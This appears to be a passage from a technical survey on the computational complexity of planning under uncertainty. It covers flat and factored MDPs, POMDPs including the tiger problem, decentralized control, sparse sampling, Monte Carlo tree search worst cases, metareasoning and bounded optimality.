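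A long deadline can make flat planning provably intractable too. The flat entries in the table assume that the agent has no deadline or one that is polynomial in the size of the model. A deadline of 2^100 steps takes only 31 digits to write down, but value iteration would need one round for each step. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that choosing the best first action is EXP-complete when the deadline is written in digits, which settled a question that had been open since 1987.

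Planning with a distant deadline is harder than planning with no deadline. Without a deadline, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and linear programming finds one in polynomial time. A deadline can make the best action also depend on how many steps are left. For example, an agent might take a risky shortcut only when it is too late for the safe route.

### Choosing some variables and leaving the rest to chance

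Short plans combine choice and chance in the same way as E-MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of one group of variables makes a formula true for more than half of the settings of the remaining variables.

In the running example, suppose the agent controls x1 and chance sets x2 and x3. If x1 is false, the formula holds only when x2 is true, which is 2 of the 4 settings of x2 and x3. If x1 is true, the formula holds when x2 or x3 is true, which is 3 of the 4 settings. The answer to E-MAJSAT is yes, because choosing x1 = true satisfies the formula in more than half of the settings.

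Finding a short plan reduces to E-MAJSAT. The first group of variables encodes the agent's actions, the second encodes coin tosses, and the formula is true when these actions and tosses lead to the goal. For three-step plans in the sand-castle domain, three variables record whether each action is "dig" or "build". Every probability in the domain is a multiple of 1/4, so two fair coin tosses per step are enough, giving 64 possible outcomes. "Dig, dig, build" reaches the goal in 28 of them and "build, build, build" in 37, which is more than half, so there is a three-step plan with a success probability above 1/2. For thresholds θ other than 1/2, the padding used earlier to turn counting into majority questions moves the threshold to 1/2.

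The reduction in the other direction proves that planning is hard. Given a formula, it creates a domain in which all variables start false and the agent has an action for setting each variable it controls to true. Another action, "evaluate", sets the remaining variables at random and checks the formula. In the running example, "set x1, evaluate" succeeds with probability 3/4, while "evaluate" alone succeeds with probability 1/2. The domain records that the agent has used "evaluate", and if that attempt fails, the agent can no longer reach the goal. Without this rule, the agent could keep evaluating until a random assignment satisfied the formula.

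The running example belongs to an easy family. Akmal and Williams give a polynomial-time algorithm for E-MAJSAT when each clause has at most two literals. They also show that it is NP^PP-complete when one clause can have any length and the rest have at most six literals. Their fast algorithm doesn't extend to planning in general, because describing a domain with short clauses usually requires helper variables, which distort the fraction of satisfying assignments just as they do when an agent conditions on evidence.

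### Why restricting plans has opposite effects

Requiring a short plan raises flat planning from P-complete to NP-complete. A short plan may have to take the same action in several states, even when the best action differs between them.

The hardness proof in Littman and colleagues makes this conflict explicit. Like Park's proof about MAP on polytrees, it starts with a random choice of one clause. The agent then sets the variables one at a time and reaches the goal if it has satisfied that clause. An unrestricted agent can see the chosen clause and satisfy it. A plan with only enough steps to set each variable once can't branch, so it must satisfy every clause to be certain of success. For the contradictory formula "x1 and (not x1)", an agent that sees the clause always succeeds, but a fixed sequence succeeds only half the time. The flat model stays small because its states record only the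 chosen clause, the current variable and whether the clause is satisfied yet. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, it has about 81,000 states.

Planning is no longer hard if the agent can use a looping plan with at least as many steps as there are states. Such a plan has room for the best action in each state, and finding these actions takes polynomial time.

In factored models, planning is EXP-complete in general, PSPACE-complete when restricted to short plans with loops, and NP^PP-complete when restricted to short plans without loops. An unrestricted policy may have to specify an action for each of 2^n states, while a nondeterministic algorithm can guess a short plan and then evaluate it.

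Liberatore proves that some factored MDPs have no optimal policy of polynomial size, even one written as a logic circuit, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most theorists think unlikely. This needs a separate proof from hardness because a hard problem can have a short answer. Liberatore's example is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves even though its answer is a single bit.

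Suppose the state contains a randomly drawn formula with n variables, and the agent has to find a satisfying assignment. An optimal policy must succeed on every satisfiable formula of that size. If a small circuit could represent this policy for each n, small circuits could solve SAT. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

An agent that looks only for short plans solves a different problem and may do much worse. If the agent sees 20 random coin flips and must then match them all, the best fixed sequence of actions succeeds about once in a million attempts, while a conditional plan with about 40 steps always succeeds. But in some domains, limiting size reduces performance only slightly. Littman and colleagues cite work by Boutilier and Dearden, who limited the size of the decision trees that represent policies and still got approximately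 optimal results.

Majercik and Littman's planner MAXPLAN (1998) was an early attempt to search for good short plans. The alternative is to keep unrestricted policies and accept an approximate value. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001) proves that estimating the best achievable reward in a factored MDP to within any fixed additive error is EXP-hard. However, the proof uses rewards as large as 2^(2^m), where m grows with the size of the problem, so a fixed error is tiny by comparison. The proof doesn't show that estimating a probability of success to within 0.01 is equally hard.

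## Planning with hidden state or several agents

Many agents cannot see the state they are in. A robot's sensors miss things, and a doctor sees test results but not the disease. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation after each action instead of seeing the state. The agent knows the probability of each observation in each state, but has to work out which state it is probably in.

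### Belief states and the tiger problem

In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors with equal probability. The agent can open either door or listen. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Suppose listening loses 1 point, opening the safe door earns 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and the game ends when a door opens.

The agent's belief state is the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into

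b'(s') = Pr(o | s') × Σ_s Pr(s' | s, a) × b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so one report of "left" raises the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the two reports disagree, the probability returns to 0.5.

Opening a door immediately loses 45 points on average. Opening the door that seems safe loses an average of 6.5 points after one report and gains 6.7 after two reports that agree. The best policy is to keep listening until one door has been reported safe three more times than the other, which earns about 5.2 points on average after subtracting the points lost by listening. Stopping at a lead of two earns 4.0, and waiting for a lead of four earns 4.2.

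The belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its next decision, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. Value iteration works on this MDP in principle, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs. An agent could also search through policies directly. With three actions and two observations, a ten-step policy is a tree with 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 nodes. Each node can have any of the three actions, so there are 3^1023 policies, or about 10^488.

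The tiger problem is much easier than this number suggests. Nine reports can form 512 different sequences, but these produce only ten different beliefs, because all that matters is how many more reports favor one side than the other. Other problems have no such shortcut. Rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.1 leaves 11 possible beliefs for two states, about 20 million for 20 and about 63 billion for 50. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, say planners face two "curses": the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of rounded beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states.

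### Planning with a deadline

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward. The models are flat, and any deadline is shorter than the number of states.

| What the agents see | Deadline | Complexity | Assumption needed to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent sees the state | Yes | P-complete | – |
| One agent sees nothing | Yes | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
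| One agent sees noisy signs | Yes | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| One agent sees nothing or noisy signs | No | Undecidable | None |
| Two agents each see their own signs | Yes | NEXP-complete | None |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the PSPACE result in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. The problem is in PSPACE for the same reason that polynomial-depth planning in factored models is, except that the argument uses beliefs in place of states.

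Hiding one piece of information is enough to make planning hard. In the small flat model from the previous section, chance picks one clause of a formula and the agent sets the variables to satisfy it. If the clause is hidden, even an agent with an unrestricted policy must satisfy every clause to be certain of success. If chance also sets every second variable and the agent sees each value, the agent must be able to satisfy every clause however chance sets its variables. The problem is then PSPACE-hard, like polynomial-depth factored planning, although the state still needs to record only the clause, the current variable, its latest value and whether the clause is satisfied.

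Restricting the agent to simple policies makes the problem easier, but it remains intractable. Finding the best policy that depends only on the latest observation is NP-hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that it is NP-hard even to find one that performs at least as well as the average of all such policies. Mundhenk showed in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) that, for policies with short descriptions, evaluating one is PP-complete and finding the best is NP^PP-complete, as for short plans in factored MDPs.

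### Planning without a deadline

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that planning with hidden state and no deadline is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every instance, however long it runs. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, and it holds even for agents that observe nothing, whose policies are infinite sequences of actions.

Their proof turns any computer program into a POMDP in which the agent must write out a record of the program's run. A machine with two counters can carry out any computation, so the record can consist of blocks of repeated symbols whose lengths give the counters' values. The POMDP must check that successive blocks have the right lengths, but it has a fixed number of states and cannot count arbitrarily high.

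It can compare the lengths of two blocks, with m and n symbols, by tossing coins. One test picks a block at random and tosses two coins for each of its symbols, so all the coins land heads with probability (4^-m + 4^-n)/2. The other test tosses one coin for each symbol in both blocks, so all the coins land heads with probability 2^-(m+n). These probabilities are equal if m = n. Otherwise, the two-coin test is at least 25% more likely to give all heads. For blocks of 3 and 4 symbols, the probabilities are 5/512 and 4/512. These small differences take many repetitions to detect, but an agent without a deadline can repeat its record forever.

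If the program halts, an agent that keeps writing the correct record earns an average reward close to 1. If the program never halts, every policy earns close to 0. An algorithm that could even roughly estimate the best average reward would therefore solve the halting problem.

Discounting helps an agent that can accept an approximate answer. Whether the discounted reward exceeds a threshold is still undecidable, but an algorithm can estimate the best reward to any chosen accuracy by ignoring rewards far in the future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 149 steps adds less than 0.01. The algorithm then has to plan for only a limited number of steps, though this can still take exponential time.

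### Why good approximations are hard too

When an agent has a deadline, guaranteeing even a small fraction of the best reward is hard. *Nonapproximability Results* proves that if P ≠ PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the best achievable reward to within a fixed factor, however large.

The proof is simplest for an agent that sees nothing, for which the same conclusion follows from P ≠ NP. In each round, the environment secretly picks a random clause, the agent sets the variables, and the agent continues only if the clause is satisfied. It earns a reward if it survives n² rounds, where n is the number of clauses, so a formula with 20 clauses takes 400 rounds. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the agent can repeat it and always succeed. If not, the agent survives each round with probability at most 19/20, and all 400 with probability at most about one in 800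 million. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve SAT.

A flat model has too few states to store a whole assignment, so an agent that receives observations could cheat by setting a variable to one value and later claiming another. To prevent this, the POMDP in the proof stores the value of one randomly chosen variable in its hidden state. If the agent contradicts that value during the formula check, it loses all future rewards. Over many rounds, an agent that cheats can expect less total reward than one that doesn't.

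These proofs don't rely on enormous rewards, unlike the earlier result about approximating factored MDPs. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites several proofs that estimating the best value to within a fixed additive error is PSPACE-hard even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. These are all worst-case results, and *Nonapproximability Results* notes that existing algorithms are fast and nearly optimal on many instances.

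### Several agents with separate observations

In a decentralised POMDP, several agents share one reward, but each sees only its own observations. Examples include a team of robots playing football and controllers at different points in a power grid. A planner can plan for all the agents together in advance, but during the task each agent must act on what it has seen itself.

Suppose two agents listen to the same tiger and receive independent reports. An agent that has heard "left" twice is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only about 70% sure that its partner also heard "left" twice. If they need to open the same door together, each must consider what the other may have heard and how the other would respond, as well as where the tiger is.

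*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Here the certificate is a table listing each agent's action after every possible history. P is known to be smaller than NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance. If EXP ≠ NEXP, as most theorists believe, no exponential-time algorithm does either.

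The proof uses the problem of tiling a huge square grid, such as one with 1,024 squares on each side, so that neighbouring tiles match and a particular tile goes in the corner.

1. Chance picks two squares by tossing 40 coins and tells each agent the position of one of them.
2. Each agent names a tile for its square.
3. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for the corner.

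The agents can be sure of not losing a point only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of all 1,048,576 squares. A single agent that saw both positions could choose a suitable pair of tiles each time without a tiling of the whole grid. The model stays small because it reveals the positions one binary digit at a time and records only how they are related, such as whether the squares are neighbours.

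In this proof, neither agent sees how the squares are related. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues later proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two agents who can't share their observations, even when those observations together always determine the state.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that the complexity jumps from PSPACE to NEXP because the agents lack a common belief state, and notes that making every observation public turns the problem back into an ordinary POMDP. However, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. These findings are compatible if messages are limited or carry a penalty, because the agents must then also decide when a message is worth sending. Two robots pushing a box, for example, may lose time whenever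 they stop to exchange information. Goldman and Zilberstein also identified easier cases, including some goal-directed problems that they could solve optimally in polynomial time.

### When observations are informative enough

Golowich and colleagues noticed that some of the hard POMDPs give the agent no information at all about the hidden state. They asked whether planning becomes easier if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, γ-observability, compares any two beliefs b and b' at any step. Let Ob be the distribution of observations when b gives the probabilities of the states. The condition is

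‖Ob − Ob'‖₁ ≥ γ × ‖b − b'‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. In the tiger problem, certainty of "left" and certainty of "right" differ by 2. The resulting distributions of reports, (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85), differ by 1.4, so γ = 0.7. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2.

For a POMDP with S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time

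H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε) / γ⁴)

where C is a constant. For fixed γ this is quasi-polynomial, which means that the exponent grows only logarithmically or as a power of the logarithm. With n = 100, n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10^13, compared with about 10^30 for 2^n.

The algorithm works because informative observations make an agent's starting belief irrelevant. If one agent starts with the correct belief and another treats all states as equally likely, the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most S × (1 − γ⁴)^t. An agent can therefore choose actions using only a short window of recent actions and observations. With two states and γ = 0.7, the bound falls below 0.01 after 20 steps. But with three actions and two observations, there are about 4 × 10^15 windows of that length, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical algorithm even for a tiny problem.

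If the exponential time hypothesis is true, quasi-polynomial time is close to the best possible. Golowich and colleagues prove that, under this hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time (SAHO)^(o(log(SAHO/ε) / γ)), where o(...) means any function that grows more slowly than the expression in brackets. This lower bound rules out polynomial time even for fixed γ, but leaves a gap between 1/γ and 1/γ⁴ in the exponent.

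Observations can differ between every pair of states and still fail to distinguish mixtures of states. Suppose a machine has four lamps and lights one at random from a pair that depends on its state: 1 or 2 in state A, 3 or 4 in B, 1 or 3 in C, and 2 or 4 in D. Any two states produce clearly different distributions, but an even mixture of A and B lights each lamp with probability 1/4, as does an even mixture of C and D, so γ = 0. Golowich and colleagues prove that if the condition applies only to pairs of states, planning can take time exponential in some fixed power of the problem's size, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis.

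### Decodable POMDPs

Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if, at every step, some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The rule may use random numbers. In the tiger problem, believing each report gives ρ = 0.85. With the four lamps, guessing between the two states that could have lit the lamp gives ρ = 1/2, although γ = 0. For any fixed ρ, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time

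polynomial in the input size × (C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε) / ρ)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. If ρ = 1/2, at least one of ten successive guesses is right with probability above 99.9%. An agent that knew when its latest correct guess happened could ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know, so it tracks the probability that this happened one step ago, two steps ago and so on. This summary stays small even when the true belief depends on the whole history, so the proof doesn't need old information to become irrelevant.

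Every γ-observable POMDP is also decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ². Substituting this into the new bound improves the exponent's dependence on γ from 1/γ⁴ to 1/γ². The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues still applies, so the new condition doesn't make a polynomial-time algorithm possible. But linear programming finds the best ρ for a given model in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

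### Which real tasks satisfy these conditions

Both conditions restrict only the observations and allow the state to change in any way. Golowich and colleagues consider this realistic because an engineer often can't change how a system behaves but can add or improve sensors. A location sensor that is right 90% of the time and otherwise returns nothing has γ = ρ = 0.9. A robot that can read a corridor's number but can't tell which of its four doors it is facing has ρ = 1/4.

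Tasks with many hidden possibilities and few distinct observations don't meet these conditions. Observability requires at least as many observations as states, and in a decodable POMDP the states can outnumber the observations by a factor of at most 1/ρ. In a game of Battleship with one two-square ship on a 10 × 10 board, the ship can lie in 180 positions, but each shot reveals only a hit or a miss. So ρ is at most 1/90, and it is far smaller with several ships. Medical tests can have the same problem when they leave much of a patient's condition unmeasured.

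Tasks in which the agent must choose when to gather information also fail. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem could rest for a step without hearing anything. Both positions of the tiger would then give the same observation, so γ would be 0. Guessing the tiger's position at random would still give ρ = 1/2, but with 1,000 possible hiding places ρ would be only 1/1,000. An accurate report every tenth step doesn't satisfy either condition if the steps between are silent. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a version of observability that combines several steps would allow fast planning.

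The time bounds are also much less useful for factored models. A model with 100 yes/no variables has 2^100 states, so either condition with a fixed γ or ρ requires an astronomical number of possible observations. An agent with such a model needs some other restriction on its problem. For example, a small set of beliefs may come close to every belief the agent can reach, as in the tiger problem. Dobson and colleagues attribute this restriction to Hsu and others. Many practical planners instead search ahead only from the agent's current belief.

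## Choosing an action before a deadline

The planning results so far measure how long it takes to find a good policy, assuming the world doesn't change while the agent computes. An agent facing a chess clock or an approaching obstacle has a fixed amount of computation for each decision, so the relevant measure is how good an action it can find within that limit.

The agent needs an action only for its current state or belief. It can act, see what happens and plan again, so it never has to write down a policy for all 2^n states. But to compare two actions, it still has to estimate what would follow from each.

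### Sparse sampling

An agent with a simulator can plan in a world with any number of states, even infinitely many. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, use it as follows:

1. From the current state, simulate each of the k actions C times.
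2. Do the same from every resulting state, down to a depth of H steps.
3. Give the final states a value of 0 and work backwards. An action's value is its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states. A state's value is that of its best action.
4. Take the action with the highest value in the current state.

This method is value iteration with a small sample of next states in place of the sum over all of them. Ten samples give a poor estimate of the distribution over next states, but the planner needs only the average value of those states. As with forward sampling, the number of samples needed to estimate that average doesn't depend on the number of states.

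The planner's running time grows exponentially with its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. If it samples each of k actions C times at every state, each state in the tree leads to k × C more, so a search with horizon H simulates about (kC)^H steps. With 2 actions, 10 samples per action and a horizon of 10, that is about 10^13 steps, which take 118 days at a million steps a second. At that speed, an agent with one second per decision can search 4 steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it search 6 steps ahead.

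Guaranteeing near-optimal behaviour takes far more computation. Suppose γ is 0.9 and rewards are at most 1, so no policy's total reward can exceed 10. To guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the best, the theorem's formulas require a depth of 101 and about 9 × 10^12 samples per action, or more than 10^1300 steps. Kearns and colleagues found that sampling less at deeper levels reduces the running time to roughly its square root, which doesn't help much here.

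A planner that can only call the simulator provably needs exponentially many calls in the worst case. For example, two actions might lead left or right down a tree of depth H, with the only reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Any planner has to try a large share of the 2^H leaves to find it, which for H = 30 means hundreds of millions of calls. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. However, it doesn't cover a planner that can read the simulator's code, where the position of the reward might be written down. If the code instead gives the reward when the agent's moves satisfy a formula, finding the reward means solving SAT, so the hardness again depends on an assumption such as P ≠ NP.

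Planning is easier in many worlds than in this tree because different paths often lead to the same states. The planner can merge these copies, so no level of the tree is wider than the number of reachable states. In continuous worlds, two sampled states are almost never identical, so there is rarely anything to merge. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) proposes a planner for such worlds in which all branches at the same depth share one layer of sampled states. The planner adapts less to each sample but can process far more of them.

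### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling searches bad actions as thoroughly as good ones, and it can't recommend an action until the whole tree is complete. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, an algorithm designed to make few errors if stopped early and to find the best action if run for long enough. UCT is the best-known form of Monte Carlo tree search.

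UCT simulates one complete episode after another from the current state and records the average total reward that followed each action. In each state it treats the choice of action as a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts, known as a bandit problem. It picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the state and n is the number of times it has tried the action there. Suppose that after 100 visits one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials and another has averaged 0.4 over 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.36, so UCT tries the second action again. If it keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and UCT returns to the first.

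In tests on artificial two-player games with D moves and two options per move, the number of episodes UCT needed grew roughly as 2^(D/2), although the games have 2^D possible endings. Alpha-beta search, the standard exact method for such games, did about as well, but UCT was sometimes faster if a small rate of wrong moves was acceptable.

Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that the probability of choosing a wrong action tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, proved this kind of convergence for a bonus that grows as a power of N instead of the logarithm of N. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the 2019 proof covers worlds without chance, and later work extended it to those with chance.

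### A very slow worst case

A search that converges to the best action in the limit can still perform terribly before any realistic deadline. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this with a chain of D decisions to leave or continue. With D = 20, leaving at the first decision earns 0.95, leaving at the second earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all the way earns 1. In early samples, leaving sooner always earns more, so the search rarely continues far enough to discover the reward of 1.

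*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects a slip in the 2007 proof and extends the result to the search rule in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. That rule's bonus is c√N / (n + 1) when the program's neural network has no preference between the two actions. The search continues down the chain only when the bonus outweighs the 1/D advantage of leaving, so for a state to receive m visits, the state before it needs at least (m / (cD))² visits.

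With c = 2 and D = 20, for a state to get 10,000 visits, the state before it must get at least 62,500, the one before that 2.4 million, and the one before that 3.7 billion. Continuing back to the start shows that the search needs at least 2^256 episodes, or about 10^77, to first find the reward of 1, while trying every path in a tree of depth 20 would take about a million. With UCT's logarithmic bonus, the lower bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

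An agent that acts after a second would lose little in this example, because leaving at once earns 0.95. But the loss is large if every reward for leaving is halved, because the agent then gets 0.475 instead of 1. By the same argument, at least 2^64 episodes are still required, which would take more than half a million years at a million episodes a second.

These bounds assume that the search keeps revisiting finished paths. They would not apply to a program that visited each path only once, although Orseau and Munos describe a version of the example with an infinite tree to rule out this exception.

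Coquelin and Munos also proposed a safer version of UCT with much larger bonuses near the start of the tree. Its worst case is only exponential in D. But it explores almost evenly for an exponentially long time, even if every reward is 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. Ordinary UCT would quickly favor the better branch in that case.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such worst cases don't explain why UCT plays Go well with the few iterations available during a game. It instead analyzes trees that contain a short winning strategy, where UCT works. The worst case still matters to an agent that can't tell which kind of tree it is searching, because a good average reward so far is no evidence that it has found the best branch.

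### Search when the state is hidden

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) extended UCT to agents that can't see the state. Its planner, POMCP, builds a tree of action-observation histories instead of states. It stores the agent's belief as a collection of sample states, called particles, and starts each simulated episode from a particle drawn at random.

After the agent acts and receives a real observation, POMCP updates the belief by running the simulator from random particles. It keeps a new state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. This is rejection sampling, so unlikely observations take many simulator runs to match. Over a long task, the particles can also fail to include the true state, so POMCP adds random variation to them to reduce this risk.

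Silver and Veness prove that POMCP finds the best policy in the limit if the belief is correct, but the proof relies on UCT's convergence and doesn't bound the time needed. In practice, POMCP ran hundreds of thousands of simulations per second and performed well on 10 × 10 Battleship, which has about 10^18 states, and on a version of Pac-Man with hidden information, which has about 10^56. Battleship meets neither of the conditions on observations that make planning provably fast, so those conditions aren't necessary for good play. POMCP's scores were high, but nobody can easily check whether its play was close to optimal in games of this size.

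### Learned values and policies

A value function learned from past experience can shorten a search. It estimates how much reward will follow from a state, so the search can stop early and use the estimate instead of simulating further.

This example again uses γ = 0.9 and a maximum total of 10, and it ignores sampling error. If the planner gives its final states a value of 0, it needs a depth of 44 to bring the error from stopping early below 0.1. If it instead has estimates of those values that are never wrong by more than 0.2, a depth of 7 is enough, because discounting shrinks their error on the way back to the current state. With 2 actions and 10 samples per action, this reduces the search from more than 10^57 simulated steps to about 1.3 billion, which takes about 21 minutes at a million steps a second.

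A learned policy reduces the number of actions to consider. If it narrows 30 legal moves to 3 at each of seven steps, the search has ten million times fewer paths to cover.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for Go, chess and shogi, combines both with tree search. One neural network gives each position a value and each legal move a weight, P, and the search picks the move with the highest value of

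average value + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

The program plays against itself, then trains the network to predict the winner and to imitate the moves the search chose. A better network improves the next search, which provides better training data. MuZero, from 2019, also learns its own simulator, so it can search ahead without being given the rules of the game.

This guidance is only as good as the network. In the chain of decisions above, accurate values would lead the search straight to the best reward. But if the network wrongly favours leaving, the search takes even longer to correct it. Halving the weight on "continue" quadruples the minimum number of visits that the preceding state needs. The depth of 7 also depended on an error bound that holds in every state the search reaches, and training alone doesn't provide one. (What a network can compute in a single pass is a separate limit.)

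### The value of a computation

UCT is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it can return an answer whenever it stops, and the answer usually improves the longer it runs. An agent using such an algorithm has to decide when to stop and which computations to run first. Making these decisions is called metareasoning.

In decision theory, the value of a computation is how much the agent expects it to improve its choice of action, minus the value lost to the time it takes. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1, and digging without finding anything is worth 0.

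| Site | Value if the metal is there | Probability | Average value of digging | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 | 1/8 | 0.625 | 2 |
| Silver | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Copper | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

Without tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. The silver test is always right. If it is positive, the robot gets 3, and if it is negative, the robot can do something else worth 1. The average with the test is 2, so the test is worth 0.5. The copper test is also always right, but it is worth only 0.25 because the robot can already get an average of 1.5 by digging for silver. If the robot already knew that there was silver, testing for copper would be worth nothing, since no result could change its choice. The same calculation applies if the tests are steps in a computation rather than physical measurements.

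If each unit of time carries a penalty of 0.2, none of the tests is worth running, and the robot should dig for silver at once. If there is no penalty but the robot has only 5 units of time, the best plan is to test for silver first, then test for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't.

### Deciding what to compute is hard

Finding the best plan for thinking can be as hard as the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm prove three such results, all conditional and worst-case.

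- Dividing time between several anytime algorithms is NP-complete, even if the agent knows exactly how much each would improve with more time.
- Choosing which actions to evaluate is NP-hard, even if the agent can test each action only once and its value must be −1, 0 or 1.
- Choosing tests to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, because the agent's choices can alternate with random answers many times, as in polynomial-depth planning.

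The first result concerns algorithms that need time to set up before they produce any improvement. Setting up an algorithm is worthwhile only if enough time remains afterwards, so the agent must choose a set of algorithms whose setups together fit in the available time. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit.

The shortcut of running whichever test looks best on its own can fail. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot at the edge of a gap doesn't know whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. One of its three tests could identify a staircase immediately, while neither of the others could settle anything alone. With time for two tests, starting with the staircase test gives an average reward of 1/3. The best plan starts with a different test, uses the result to choose the next one, and gives an average reward of 5/12.

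Metareasoning can be impractical even when it isn't hard in this sense. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that for one class of flat planning problems, metareasoning takes only polynomial time but still requires appreciably more computation than solving the original problem. The agent would then have to decide how long to spend on metareasoning, which is another metareasoning problem, and so on without end.

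Conitzer and Sandholm don't regard their results as an argument against metareasoning, and simple rules often do well. If every algorithm's returns diminish from the start, the agent can divide its time optimally by always giving the next step to the algorithm that would gain most from it. Even with setup periods, dynamic programming can divide 300 minutes between three algorithms in a few hundred thousand operations, because the problem is hard only when the amounts of time are very large numbers. In the tiger problem, the best policy was to listen until one door led by three reports. UCT's bonus is also a quick rule for choosing the next computation, although such rules can fail badly, as the chain example shows.

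### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the endless regress by judging programs instead of individual actions or computations. They compare four standards:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its information. Choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
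- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what was the best action when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long.
- A metalevel rational agent chooses the best computations as well as the best action, but choosing the computations also takes time.
- A bounded optimal agent runs the program that does best, on average, on its particular machine and in its particular environment.

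The time a program spends on metareasoning counts against it like any other time, so the last standard can always be met. Some program on the machine must do at least as well as all the others. That program might search two steps ahead and follow a crude stopping rule. A faster machine might need a completely different program.

Limits on computation can change what counts as sensible behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. When players with unlimited reasoning play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that nearly complete cooperation also becomes an equilibrium if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

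A weakness of bounded optimality is that someone has to find the best program, which may be much harder than choosing one action. The designer can do this work before the agent faces any deadline, and the agent can reuse the program many times. But a designer who can't find the best program also can't easily tell how far a given one falls short of it. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded optimal agents only for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail sorter as their example.

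Asymptotic bounded optimality is a weaker standard than bounded optimality. On large enough problems, a program must do at least as well on a machine that is faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. An agent can meet this standard without knowing its deadline if it has a good program for each known deadline. It runs the program for 1 second, then the one for 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. Whenever it has to stop, the last completed run used more than a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

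### Credences about results not yet computed

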